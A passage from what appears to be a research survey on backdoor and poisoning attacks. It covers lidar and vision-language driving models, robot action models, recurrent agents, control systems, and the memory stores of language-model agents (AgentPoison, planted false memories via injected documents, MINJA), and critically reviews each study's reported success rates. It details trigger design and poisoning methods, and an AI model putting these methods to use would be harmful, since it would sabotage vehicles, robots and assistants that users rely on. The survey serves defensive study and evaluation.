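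To shape the ball, the researchers trained a different detector on public data and adjusted the positions of 250 points until that detector detected a car at the ball's location with high confidence. They then used the finished trigger to poison PointPillars, a widely used detector, without relying on its internal details. For comparison, they poisoned another copy with a ball of randomly placed points.

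| Trigger and victim | Reported as a car | Not reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| Random ball, pedestrians | 29% | 71% |
| Shaped ball, pedestrians | 63% | 37% |
| Random ball, cyclists | 55% | 45% |
| Shaped ball, cyclists | 83% | 15% |

Shaping the ball raised the average rate of false cars from 42% to 73%. But both the shaped and random balls disrupted nearly every detection, and the random one did so slightly more often. The results don't include a test of the same ball on a detector trained on clean data, so we can't tell how much of the disruption comes from the backdoor. The ball starts out two metres across, and Parsons and Li copy its points until there are 1,000. That many extra points could plausibly hide a pedestrian from a detector without a backdoor too. The figures also include any car reported with a confidence of at least 0.1, which is a lenient threshold.

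The trigger transferred less well to SECOND, a detector that processes the point cloud differently. Even with 10% of the scans poisoned and looser criteria for success, the shaped ball produced false cars 47.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the random ball. The shaped ball did better only among confident detections, with 25.5% against 8% at a threshold of 0.5.

All of these tests inserted points into recorded KITTI scans. Parsons and Li say they have not built the object, but they outline a portable version, a cluster of 30 small reflectors about 40 centimetres across that a cyclist could carry. This version is unlikely to match their main result, because in their tests the rate of false car detections stayed low for balls less than about two metres across.

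### Graffiti and the language of the question

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a written question and answers in text. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with a two-part trigger in such a model. They used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in recorded street scenes, and they translated the question into another language, for example from English into Chinese. When both parts were present, the model was meant to add the attacker's text to an otherwise plausible answer.

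With both triggers, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time on the smaller version of the model and 90% on the larger, averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Translation accounted for nearly all of that success. Used alone, it produced the target text 85% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger, compared with 30% and 11.7% for graffiti alone. Adding graffiti to translation therefore lowered the success rate on the larger model. However, the small differences may be chance, since every rate at a single poisoning level is a multiple of 5%, consistent with only 20 triggered test cases.

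Wang and colleagues argue that requiring both parts of the trigger makes accidental activation less likely. They report false-positive rates of 0.19% and zero, but these come from clean inputs with neither part. These rates don't show whether the model misbehaves when only one part is present, which matters because a passenger might ask a question in Chinese with no graffiti in sight.

The model in this experiment answered questions about still pictures and did not drive. None of the newer driving studies here let a backdoored network steer or brake a moving vehicle, and none tested a production car on a public road. Even if a backdoored detector responds to its trigger, the rest of the car's software could still block or smooth out the error.

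### How a backdoor takes over a sequence of movements

Robot experiments come closer to testing the whole path from sight to movement. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movement. For a typical arm that movement is seven numbers,

a = [ΔPₓ, ΔPᵧ, ΔP_z, ΔRₓ, ΔRᵧ, ΔR_z, G].

The first three numbers move the hand, the next three turn it, and G sets the gripper, with 0 for open and 1 for closed. If the distances are in metres, [0.01, 0, −0.02, 0, 0, 0, 0] moves the open hand one centimetre forward and two down. The model OpenVLA divides each number's range into 256 steps and predicts one step for each number in turn, much as a language model predicts words. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

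Vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations, each containing an instruction, a series of images and the corresponding movements. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of attacks on these models and adds a new one, BackdoorVLA. It makes a robot carry out a different task from start to finish, whereas earlier backdoors mostly made the robot fail or freeze.

In their experiment with a real robot arm, the ordinary task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by adding a blue cube to the scene and a chosen word to the instruction, and replacing the movements with those for picking up a piece of fried chicken and dropping it in a rubbish bin. Training on the clean and poisoned demonstrations together installed the backdoor, as it does in an image classifier.

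When someone later gives an instruction containing the chosen word while the cube is on the table, the model's first output moves the hand towards the chicken instead of the cup. The cube stays in view and the word stays in the instruction, so later outputs continue the movement through the grasp, lift and release. Any of these stages can fail. If the sequence had four stages that succeeded independently, each would need to succeed about 84% of the time for the whole sequence to succeed half the time, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

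Li and colleagues ran the attack in LIBERO, a simulator with 40 household tasks, and on a Franka arm, a common research robot. They counted a trial as a success only if the robot performed the attacker's whole sequence.

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacker's sequence completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 87.6% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast, simulation | 75.5% | 48.2% |
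| π0-fast, real arm | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The attack apparently worked as well on the real arm as in simulation, while ordinary performance fell by 15 points. But the real arm was tested on only three simple tasks, so the two settings were not equally hard. Elsewhere Li and colleagues report 43.2% for π0-fast in simulation at the same poisoning rate, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. Results also varied widely around the averages, with OpenVLA performing the attacker's sequence in every trial on one group of tasks and in 19.2% of trials on the most varied group.

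In simulation, an object in the scene was a less effective trigger than a word in the user's instruction. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on average with only the object, 67% with only the word and 58% with both. For one group of tasks on OpenVLA, the object alone worked 5% of the time and the word alone every time. The tests on the real arm used both together, so we cannot tell from their 50% success rate how well a blue cube alone would work for an attacker who can leave an object on a table but cannot change what the user says.

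A second backdoor, TabVLA, did much worse on hardware. It makes the robot open its gripper when the trigger appears. With a visual trigger, the attack on π0-fast succeeded 94% of the time in simulation and 20% on the real arm. Li and colleagues also tried an adversarial patch, which needs no backdoor, and counted any failed task as a success for the attack. By that measure, the patch succeeded 42.5% of the time on the real arm. The robot with BackdoorVLA installed failed 40% of its ordinary tasks with no trigger present, so the patch may have caused very few additional failures.

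### Backdoors in the path from noise to action

Other robot models produce movements by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a whole group of movements. Let ε be the random starting point, A the right action and τ a clock that runs from 0 to 1. During training, the partly formed action is

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

and the network learns the velocity that leads from noise to action, which is A − ε. In use, it follows the predicted velocity in small steps until τ reaches 1.

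*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks this process in the model π0. The attack trains the network to head for a malicious action A* during the early part of the path, up to τ = 0.4, when the trigger is present. In one version A* is a fixed pose, and in another it is the correct action plus a small constant offset, so the hand misses its target slightly each time. Another term in the objective keeps the malicious movement close to normal speed, so that unusually fast motion does not reveal the attack. The attacker needs full access to the model and control over its fine-tuning.

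An and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the early error growing along the rest of the path, but in the simplest case that error would disappear. Suppose the right movement is 10 centimetres, the malicious one is 4, and the noise starts at 0. By τ = 0.4 the hijacked path has reached 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. From there an unaltered network would move toward 10 at a velocity of (10 − 1.6)/0.6 = 14, and the remaining 0.6 of the path would add 8.4, for a total of 10. The attack may work because training also changed the later steps, or because real tasks allow several good movements and the early error determines which one the robot makes.

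The triggers are subtler than a coloured patch. One kind depends on the state of an ordinary object, such as an upside-down cup. The table shows the results in LIBERO for this kind of trigger and for the small-offset version of the attack.

| Task group | Tasks failed without the trigger | Tasks failed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2.2% | 100% |
| Spatial | 4.0% | 91.1% |
| Object | 1.2% | 73.1% |
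| LIBERO-10 | 17.2% | 64.4% |

The attack success rate here is the share of tasks that the robot failed, so the results without the trigger are needed to interpret it. An and colleagues trained one version without the ordinary task objective. That robot failed every task with or without the trigger, so its attack success rate was 100%.

They also checked whether the network had learned the cup's state or only its presence. With the cup inverted, the robot failed at least 95% of the time, even when they halved or doubled the cup's size or moved it elsewhere in the scene. With the cup upright or on its side, it failed about 10% of the time. When they tested an older attack, BadVLA, the network could not learn this distinction, and the robot failed only 11.2% of the Goal tasks. Li and colleagues had found that BadVLA succeeded at least 93% of the time in simulation when the trigger was a red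 mug, so an object's presence seems much easier to learn than its state.

These rates come from simulation. An and colleagues also show the attack on a Franka arm, but their main comparisons use LIBERO and do not measure how much moving to hardware lowers the rates. Halving or doubling the size of a simulated cup reasonably approximates a change of distance, but it does not reproduce glare, a hand partly covering the cup or a camera knocked out of position.

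### A trigger that the robot feels

Triggers can also reach a robot through sensors other than cameras and lasers. In *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026), the trigger is the ground under a walking robot's feet. The experiment simulated a Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, in a room with a green ball and a blue cylinder that stood for a person. A vision-language model uses a map, a list of detected objects and a summary of the forces on the feet to choose the next point to walk to. Separate software plans the route and moves the legs. After the robot has crossed a patch of small stones or low spikes, the backdoored model starts to choose points that lead towards the cylinder.

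Foot forces rise and fall with every step, and a bump against a wall can produce readings much like those from rough ground. The software therefore learns a baseline from walking on a flat floor, then measures departures from it, such as repeated small spikes or uneven loading of the legs. It marks possible contacts and holds each mark for a short time so that the planner does not miss a brief event. The model itself decides whether to act on the mark. Its training examples included ordinary bumps paired with normal behaviour, to teach it to ignore them.

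The researchers tested the trained model offline, on stored inputs of three kinds.

| Input | Desired result for the attacker | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | Normal choice of destination | 98.75% |
| Accidental bumps and jolts | Normal choice of destination | 92.50% |
| Crossing the rough patch | Move towards the "person" | 76.25% |

The middle row shows a weakness for the attacker. If each jolt independently had a 7.5% chance of setting off the backdoor, a robot that met 20 of them would have a 79% chance of misbehaving at least once, and its owner might start to investigate. The offline test also leaves out what happens after the first wrong choice. In a continuous run, the robot would walk off the patch and the forces on its feet would return to normal, but the planner would have to keep choosing the same target for the attack to continue. A real Go1 would also have sensor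 noise and slipping feet, which Zhang and colleagues could not measure from a simulated robot's stored inputs.

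## Experiments on triggers remembered or spread over time

The walking robot's software held each mark of rough ground for a moment so that the planner would not miss it. A network with recurrent state can hold such information itself. It can detect a trigger, store the detection as a number and act on it after the trigger has left the sensors' view. Someone who replays the seconds before the misbehaviour may therefore find nothing unusual.

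### How an LSTM cell holds a trigger

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network designed to keep information over many steps. Each of its cells stores a number c and updates it at every time step t:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.

Here g is new content between −1 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. The input gate i sets how much of g enters the cell, and the forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at every step. The cell outputs hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ), where o is a third gate that controls how much the rest of the network receives.

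Suppose an LSTM's memory cell c is 0 and a trigger appears for one step. If training has made the input gate i and the candidate value g close to 1 for that input, c jumps to about 1. When the trigger disappears, i falls to nearly 0, and after k more steps the cell holds about fᵏ, where f is the forget gate's value. After 100 steps, the cell keeps almost nothing if f = 0.9, 37% of the value if f = 0.99, and 90% if f = 0.999. The forget gate is a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so f reaches 0.999 when its input s is only about 6.9. Later layers can make the agent act differently depending on whether c is near 0 or near 1.

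A backdoor has a stricter time limit in a model that reads a fixed window of recent steps. The backdoor in *TrojanTO* (2025) kept such a model on the target action for up to 15 steps, but it stops working once the trigger leaves the window, which holds fewer than 20 steps.

### Two policies in one network

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid scattered with holes. The agent starts at the bottom and sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, but the attacker wants it to reach the top left.

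In normal training runs, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the user's corner and lost 1 for falling into a hole or going to the wrong place. In the other runs, a coloured patch appeared in its view at a random moment, and from then on the agent earned the point only for reaching the attacker's corner. The training program ran more of whichever type the agent was doing worse at. One ordinary network therefore learned both policies, with no separate branch for a user to find.

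The researchers demonstrated this by running the same agent twice on the same grid. In the first run, without the patch, it walked to the top right. In the second, the patch appeared at step 12 and vanished at step 13. The agent followed the user's policy until step 12, then turned and walked to the top left, although it never saw the patch again.

The first two columns of results in the table show how often in 1,000 trials agents reached the user's intended corner, and the last column shows how often they reached the attacker's.

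| Grid | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23, 23 holes | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

Both agents had trained on 17 × 17 grids. On much smaller grids the trigger often failed, perhaps because the cells had not settled before it appeared. On larger grids the backdoored agent went wrong without any trigger, and a user who compared it with a clean agent there would have noticed. On an empty 23 × 23 grid it went to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 trials, but trials on an empty grid are identical, so this counts as one mistake. Yang and colleagues use the term "unintentional trigger" for a sequence of ordinary observations that sets off the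 backdoor.

They then recorded the cells of a clean and a backdoored agent over 350 runs with the patch and 350 without. Some cells jumped when the patch appeared and soon returned to normal, while others didn't react. A few cells, all in the backdoored agent, moved to a new level and stayed there. This difference follows from the rewards. Any network may react briefly to a change in its input, but the clean agent's best route never depended on whether a patch had appeared, so training didn't reward remembering the patch. The backdoored agent had to remember it until the end of the run.

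When the researchers manually changed the values in these cells with lasting responses, the agent switched destinations and still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the cells store whether the agent has been triggered, rather than merely correlating with it. But a lasting response doesn't prove that an agent has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues expect clean agents to develop lasting responses too when a task requires them, for example when an agent must remember that it is partway through a long detour.

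### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

In the grid world, the attacker had to put a patch into the agent's view. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used a trigger that an attacker could produce just by competing against the agent. In its simulated contests between two- or four-legged bodies, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence that works while an agent runs, classes such triggers as implicit because they arise from the interaction between the players.

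The attackers first wrote a program that plays to win until a hidden flag indicates the trigger, then plays to lose. They recorded its games and trained an LSTM to copy the moves without access to the flag, so the network had to infer the flag from the opponent's motion and store it. Wang and colleagues expected that memory to fade within a few hundred steps, so they trained the losing policy to lose quickly. This cut the time to defeat by 12% to 51% compared with doing nothing.

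| Game | Victim wins, no trigger → trigger | Victim loses, no trigger → trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged | 49.9% → 23.8% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Race, two-legged | 47.1% → 9.9% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| Blocking a runner | 49.9% → 17.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

With the trigger, the victim won less often in every game. In the two-legged race, 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie, so the attacker won less often too. The experiment did not test a clean victim against an opponent that stands still. A motionless body can block the track, which may explain some of the change. In the four-legged race, a longer trigger lowered the victim's win rate further, from 40.9% with 5 steps of stillness to 5.0% with 100. Retraining the victim on 1,000 normal games raised its triggered win rate by 7 to 15 points in three games and lowered it by 5 points in the two-legged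 race.

A newer attack targets agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from each possible action. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the world model, not the part that chooses actions. The world model is trained to favour the target action while a magenta sphere is in the simulated scene and for a set interval after it disappears. The backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their clean performance and could continue the target action after the sphere was removed. Both the stored state and the position the robot has reached through its earlier actions can sustain this behaviour.

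The delays in these experiments are short. The victim's games in *BACKDOORL* mostly lasted 40 to 100 steps, which is 4 to 10 seconds for a system that makes ten decisions a second. Yang and colleagues' network had only 96 LSTM cells, and it is an open question whether a large driving network could hold a trigger for a whole journey. Recurrent state usually starts afresh with each run, so a trigger meant to work days later would need a memory store.

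### Manoeuvres by other cars

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which take a single step, from sequential ones, which unfold over several. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, built sequential triggers from the movements of other cars. In the simplest, two cars pass the victim car at the same moment, one on each side, and the victim swerves left or brakes hard.

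Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must happen and when. For two cars, the condition is

F[t₁, t₂](car 1 is in region A) and F[t₁, t₂](car 2 is in region B),

where F means "at some moment between t₁ and t₂". A program varies the cars' speeds and starting positions until a simulated manoeuvre satisfies the formula. The attackers put such manoeuvres into 10% of the recorded drives, replaced the victim's action with the unsafe one and changed the reward. They also added near misses, such as a single car passing, with the correct action. Without these, near misses alone made the agent fail 78% to 100% of its trips. With them, the figure was at most 13%.

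Five kinds of agent learned from the recordings without trying actions themselves. BC copies the recorded actions, BC-safe copies only the safer drives, and the other three also use the recorded rewards. The table shows the share of 100 simulated trips that each backdoored agent failed to complete.

| Agent | Easy roads, no trigger → trigger | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
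| BC-safe | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

On hard roads, the BC agent failed no more often with the trigger than without it, though Chen and colleagues count the attack on BC as successful. Without the trigger, the backdoored BCQ agent failed 37% of hard trips and a clean one failed none, so ordinary testing would have exposed the backdoored agent.

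Most of these agents probably do not detect a sequence either. Their input contains only the car's current motion, its route and its current distances to nearby vehicles, so they can respond to where the two cars have ended up but not to how they got there. When the researchers tried to restrict the trigger to cars passing at 60 mph, it still worked at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, as expected if the agents respond to positions. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) makes the same assumption in its formal model of behavioural triggers, in which the current state already encodes whether the trigger has occurred, so the policy needs no history.

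In recordings of real traffic, 0.13% of passes were simultaneous. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that accidental activation would be rare. At that rate, it would happen about once every 38 days to a car that others pass 20 times a day, and 26 times a day across a fleet of 1,000 such cars.

### A rhythm that the controller amplifies

A trigger can also work through its rhythm, with no single moment that matters. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, attack the low-level controllers that turn a desired distance or lane position into acceleration or steering. These contain no neural network. Leaving out the time-step factors, the common PID controller computes

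u = Kₚ × error + Kᵢ × sum of past errors + K_d × latest change in error,

and engineers tune the three constants K using recorded data. The sum is a simple form of memory.

A car under such control responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. The attacker alters the recordings so that the tuned controller stays stable but strongly amplifies one chosen frequency. To do this, the attacker maximises the peak gain, the largest factor by which the system magnifies an oscillation of any frequency. For one lane-keeping controller, changing 10% of the data points by at most a thousandth of the largest recorded value raised the peak gain from 1 to about 2.5.

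To set off the backdoor, the attacker drives ahead and alternately speeds up and slows down in cycles of about 11 seconds. An innocent car following the attacker copies the motion. The victim behind that car responds late and too strongly, and eventually runs into it while the attacker drives on. In simulation, every run ended in a crash when the attacker used accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s². With gentler driving, the crash rate was 33% for PID and 78% for LQR, a controller that weighs several measurements at once. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes with clean controllers, which links the crashes to the poisoned data. On small laboratory robots travelling at 1 m/s, the attack succeeded half the time with the mildest manoeuvre and every time with stronger ones, but each setting was run only three times.

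An automatic search for dangerous manoeuvres found one crash in 30 runs against the PID controller and none in 30 against LQR. The search always picked the action that immediately brought a collision closer, whereas this attack first lets the gap widen.

Burbano and colleagues also propose a defence for LQR with a mathematical guarantee. It chooses the controller with the best ordinary performance, subject to the condition

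peak gain < γ for every possible change to the data of size ε or less.

That is an infinite number of conditions, but a theorem called the matrix S-lemma reduces them to one inequality that standard software can handle. The defender doesn't need to find the poison. The guarantee depends on a linear model of the car and on an ε at least as large as the real tampering. It also only limits amplification, so a violent enough manoeuvre could still cause a crash.

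### When the attacker keeps the memory

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) formally models a victim with no memory. The trigger is a finite-state machine that the attacker runs. After each observation o, its memory state q updates to q′ = δ(q, o), and q determines how the trigger disturbs the victim's surroundings.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on a robot that moves on a 6 × 6 grid and slips to each side with probability 10%. The attacker sees the robot's position 80% of the time and can change the slip probability to 0 or 30%. The researchers designed the policy and the trigger together, and required the policy to score within 20% of the best possible on an undisturbed grid. It scored 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. Part of that drop did not require a compromised policy, because well-timed disturbances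 still lowered the score to 7.67 when they required the best possible score on an undisturbed grid.

### Overwriting the state without a backdoor

An attacker who cannot plant a backdoor can still interfere with a model's recurrent state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies language models that keep the same kind of running summary as Vision Mamba, but of text tokens (words or parts of words) instead of image patches. The fraction *a* of the old state that survives each step depends on the current token. The attack uses a short phrase that pushes *a* towards 0, whereas the LSTM backdoor needs a gate that stays near 1. If each token lets through at most 30% of the old state, six tokens leave less than 0.1% of it.

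In the main test, a model read the abstract of a scientific paper, one of seven such phrases, and six other abstracts, in that order, then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. Mamba's average score fell by 62%, from 0.242 to 0.091, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 62% to 55%. Two of the seven phrases had no statistically significant effect. SmolLM3, a Transformer that can access earlier text directly, stayed close to 1. But SmolLM3 had been through instruction training and Mamba had not, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to architecture.

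Jamba, a much larger hybrid of the two designs, also answered almost perfectly despite the phrases. In a separate prompt-injection test, a similar prefix raised the attacker's success rate on Jamba from 49% to 74%. The rate rose from 40% to 51% on one Transformer and fell from 27% to 17% on another. The prefix also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so overwritten state may explain only part of Jamba's increase.

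Le Mercier and colleagues did not train a hidden rule into any of these models. The phrase erases what the model has read but does not install a behaviour chosen by the attacker. Scanning the weights for a planted rule would find nothing, because the weakness lies in how Mamba updates its state.

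## Experiments on agents' stored memories

An attack that has to outlast a single run can use a memory store instead of recurrent state. All the agents in these experiments use a language model to choose their answers or actions.

### How an agent finds a memory

A typical store pairs each key, a description of a past situation, with a value that records what the agent did or learned. For a new query q, an encoder E supplies the embedding, and the agent compares it with that of each key k by cosine similarity,

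s(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖).

As in DiLu, the K entries with the highest similarity then serve as worked examples for the language model.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how an attacker can exploit retrieval by similarity. In this example, each embedding is a direction on a flat page. An ordinary query points at 0°. Three ordinary memories point at 10°, 20° and 30°, so their similarities to the query are 0.98, 0.94 and 0.87. A poisoned memory at 90° has a similarity of 0, so the agent doesn't retrieve it. If a trigger phrase turns the query to 80°, the ordinary memories' similarities fall to 0.34, 0.50 and 0.64, while the poisoned memory's rises to 0.98. The attacker therefore needs a phrase that moves almost any query into a region where the only memories are poisoned.

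### AgentPoison

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) developed AgentPoison, a method of searching for trigger phrases. They describe it as the first backdoor attack on the memories of language-model agents. It assumes that the attacker can add a few entries to the memory store and has white-box access to an encoder. Each added entry pairs a query containing the trigger with the action the attacker wants.

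The search tries a candidate trigger on a sample of ordinary queries and computes four losses:

- The uniqueness loss is minus the average distance between the triggered queries and the centres of the clusters that ordinary memories form. Minimising it moves triggered queries away from those memories.
- The compactness loss is the average distance between each triggered query and the mean of all of them. Minimising it keeps them together, so a few poisoned entries can lie close to every one.
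- The target loss is minus the probability that the language model chooses the attacker's action after reading the retrieved entries.
- The coherence loss measures how unlikely a small language model finds the wording, because a filter can easily catch odd text.

The program changes the trigger one token at a time to minimise the uniqueness loss plus λ times the compactness loss, while trying to keep the other two losses below fixed limits. On the question-answering agent, retrieval success fell from 65.5% to 25.5% without the uniqueness loss and to 38.6% without the compactness loss. The benefit of the target loss was less clear. Removing it lowered the attack's end-to-end success on the driving agent by less than two percentage points and raised it on the health-record agent from 58.3% to 83.6%.

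The table averages the results for each agent over two language models and two kinds of encoder.

| Agent | Poisoned entries | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | What counts as end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of about 23,000 | 81.2% | 57.5% | Planned path strays too far from the correct one |
| Question answering | 4 of about 10,000 | 63.8% | 68.5% | Wrong or unhelpful answer |
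| Health records | 2 of about 700 | 98.4% | 61.6% | Command to delete data |

The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate of over 80%. The detailed results average 81.2% for retrieval and 62.6% end to end (the introduction gives 82% and 63%), so the summary's figure describes retrieval. Later work such as *SMSR* (2026) quotes the 62.6%. The summary also puts the poisoning rate below 0.1%, which is true for the driving and question-answering agents but not for the health-records agent, where it was 0.29%.

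Even the 62.6% figure overstates the trigger's effect. Without any attack, the question-answering agent gave wrong answers about 44% of the time, so the trigger added roughly 25 points to its error rate. These baseline errors also explain how end-to-end success could exceed retrieval success.

The driving attack is a memory-store version of the clean-label attacks on image models. Chen and colleagues took genuine cases in which stopping was correct and added the trigger to their descriptions. The recorded actions would look correct to a reviewer, but the language model could learn from them to stop suddenly whenever the trigger appeared. In one of the four set-ups, AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate was 56.8%, compared with 53.6% for the best rival method, although AgentPoison's retrieval rate was 22 points higher.

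Triggers found with one encoder generally worked on others, including an OpenAI encoder that the researchers could only query. Rephrasing each incoming query, a simple defence, cut the attack's end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0% on health records, but left it at 50% on the driving agent and 62% on question answering. Chen and colleagues also report an average retrieval success rate of 62% with only one poisoned entry. They count retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry is poisoned, so the agent must have retrieved one entry at a time.

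### Writing, retrieval and use

AgentPoison begins with the poisoned entries already in the store. In most later attacks, the attacker has no such access and must lead the agent to write the entry itself. The chance of success is then

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

Suppose an attack writes its entry to memory 95% of the time, the agent retrieves the entry for 30% of later queries, and the entry changes the agent's behaviour in 40% of those cases. The attack succeeds 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 11.4% of the time. Another attack writes its entry only 50% of the time, but the agent retrieves it for 90% of later queries and it changes behaviour in 80% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 36% of the time. The write rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

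A write rate can also depend on an unrealistic memory store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop the attack.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages on personal assistants. The attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or code repository that a user asks the assistant to read, and these lead the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The memory might be that the user prefers one brand, or always wants exported files sent to an outside address. Planted brand preferences have also been reported in deployed assistants. The false memory can then affect later conversations that don't include the document.

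The researchers used one language model to propose attack text and another to explain why it failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. They tested it on 700 combinations, of which 500 were about preferences and beliefs and 200 were about actions such as using tools. They measured retrieval and use separately, with the false memory already in the store. The last two columns below are for action memories when the user's new request was on a related subject.

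| Model | Preference memory written | Action memory written | Action memory retrieved | Used, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

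Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the other models mainly at the writing stage, where it often refused openly. Once an action memory was stored, Claude acted on it in most related tasks. The write rates also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5's write rate for action memories fell from 91.5% to 46.5% when a separate program selected what to save. It also fell when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a set-up based on Claude's or Gemini's.

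The paper's headline range of 60% to 89% comes from the last column, so it leaves out failures to write or retrieve the memory. End to end, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations for preference memories and in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks for action memories. With unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 1% of the time for preference memories and 5% for action memories. Multiplying GPT-5.4's three rates for action memories gives 79%, higher than any end-to-end rate reported for them. The researchers measured the stages separately, so the product is only a rough guide to end-to-end success.

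They also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. Because they had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, these counts show that the attack can work on real products but don't measure how often it would.

Most of the defences they tested at the writing stage changed the assistant's instructions. One told the assistant not to form memories from outside content, another used wording refined by a program, and a third marked all outside content as untrusted. The table shows how often the assistant still wrote preference memories under the original attack and under one that the researchers had adapted to the defence.

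| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 96.8% → 93.2% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
| Refined instruction | 0.0% → 2.6% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Marked content | 69.6% → 84.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
| Plain instruction and marking | 16.0% → 26.4% | 1.8% → 2.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

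On Claude and Gemini, every defence except the plain instruction reduced the rate to nearly zero, even under the adapted attack. On the other models, the best defence varied. Marking worked well on Kimi but badly on DeepSeek, while the refined instruction worked almost perfectly on both until the attack was adapted. The plain and refined instructions didn't stop assistants from saving memories that users directly asked for. Pulipaka and colleagues also had a language model scan documents and remove the attack text before the assistant read them. The best scanner scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the attack text.

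### MINJA in an empty store and a used one

An attacker may also be an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared among many users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents one such attack, MINJA. The attacker asks plausible questions with an added note that, for example, links one patient's records to another's. The agent reasons from the note and stores the exchange as a past case. The attacker then repeats the questions with shorter and shorter notes, until the stored cases resemble what an innocent user would ask. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve those cases and return the second patient's data.

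In the original experiments, malicious records entered memory over 95% of the time, and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these results depended on the memory stores being nearly empty. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent with 50 versions of the misleading note. In some runs the store already held six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient.

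| Store and number of memories retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store, up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
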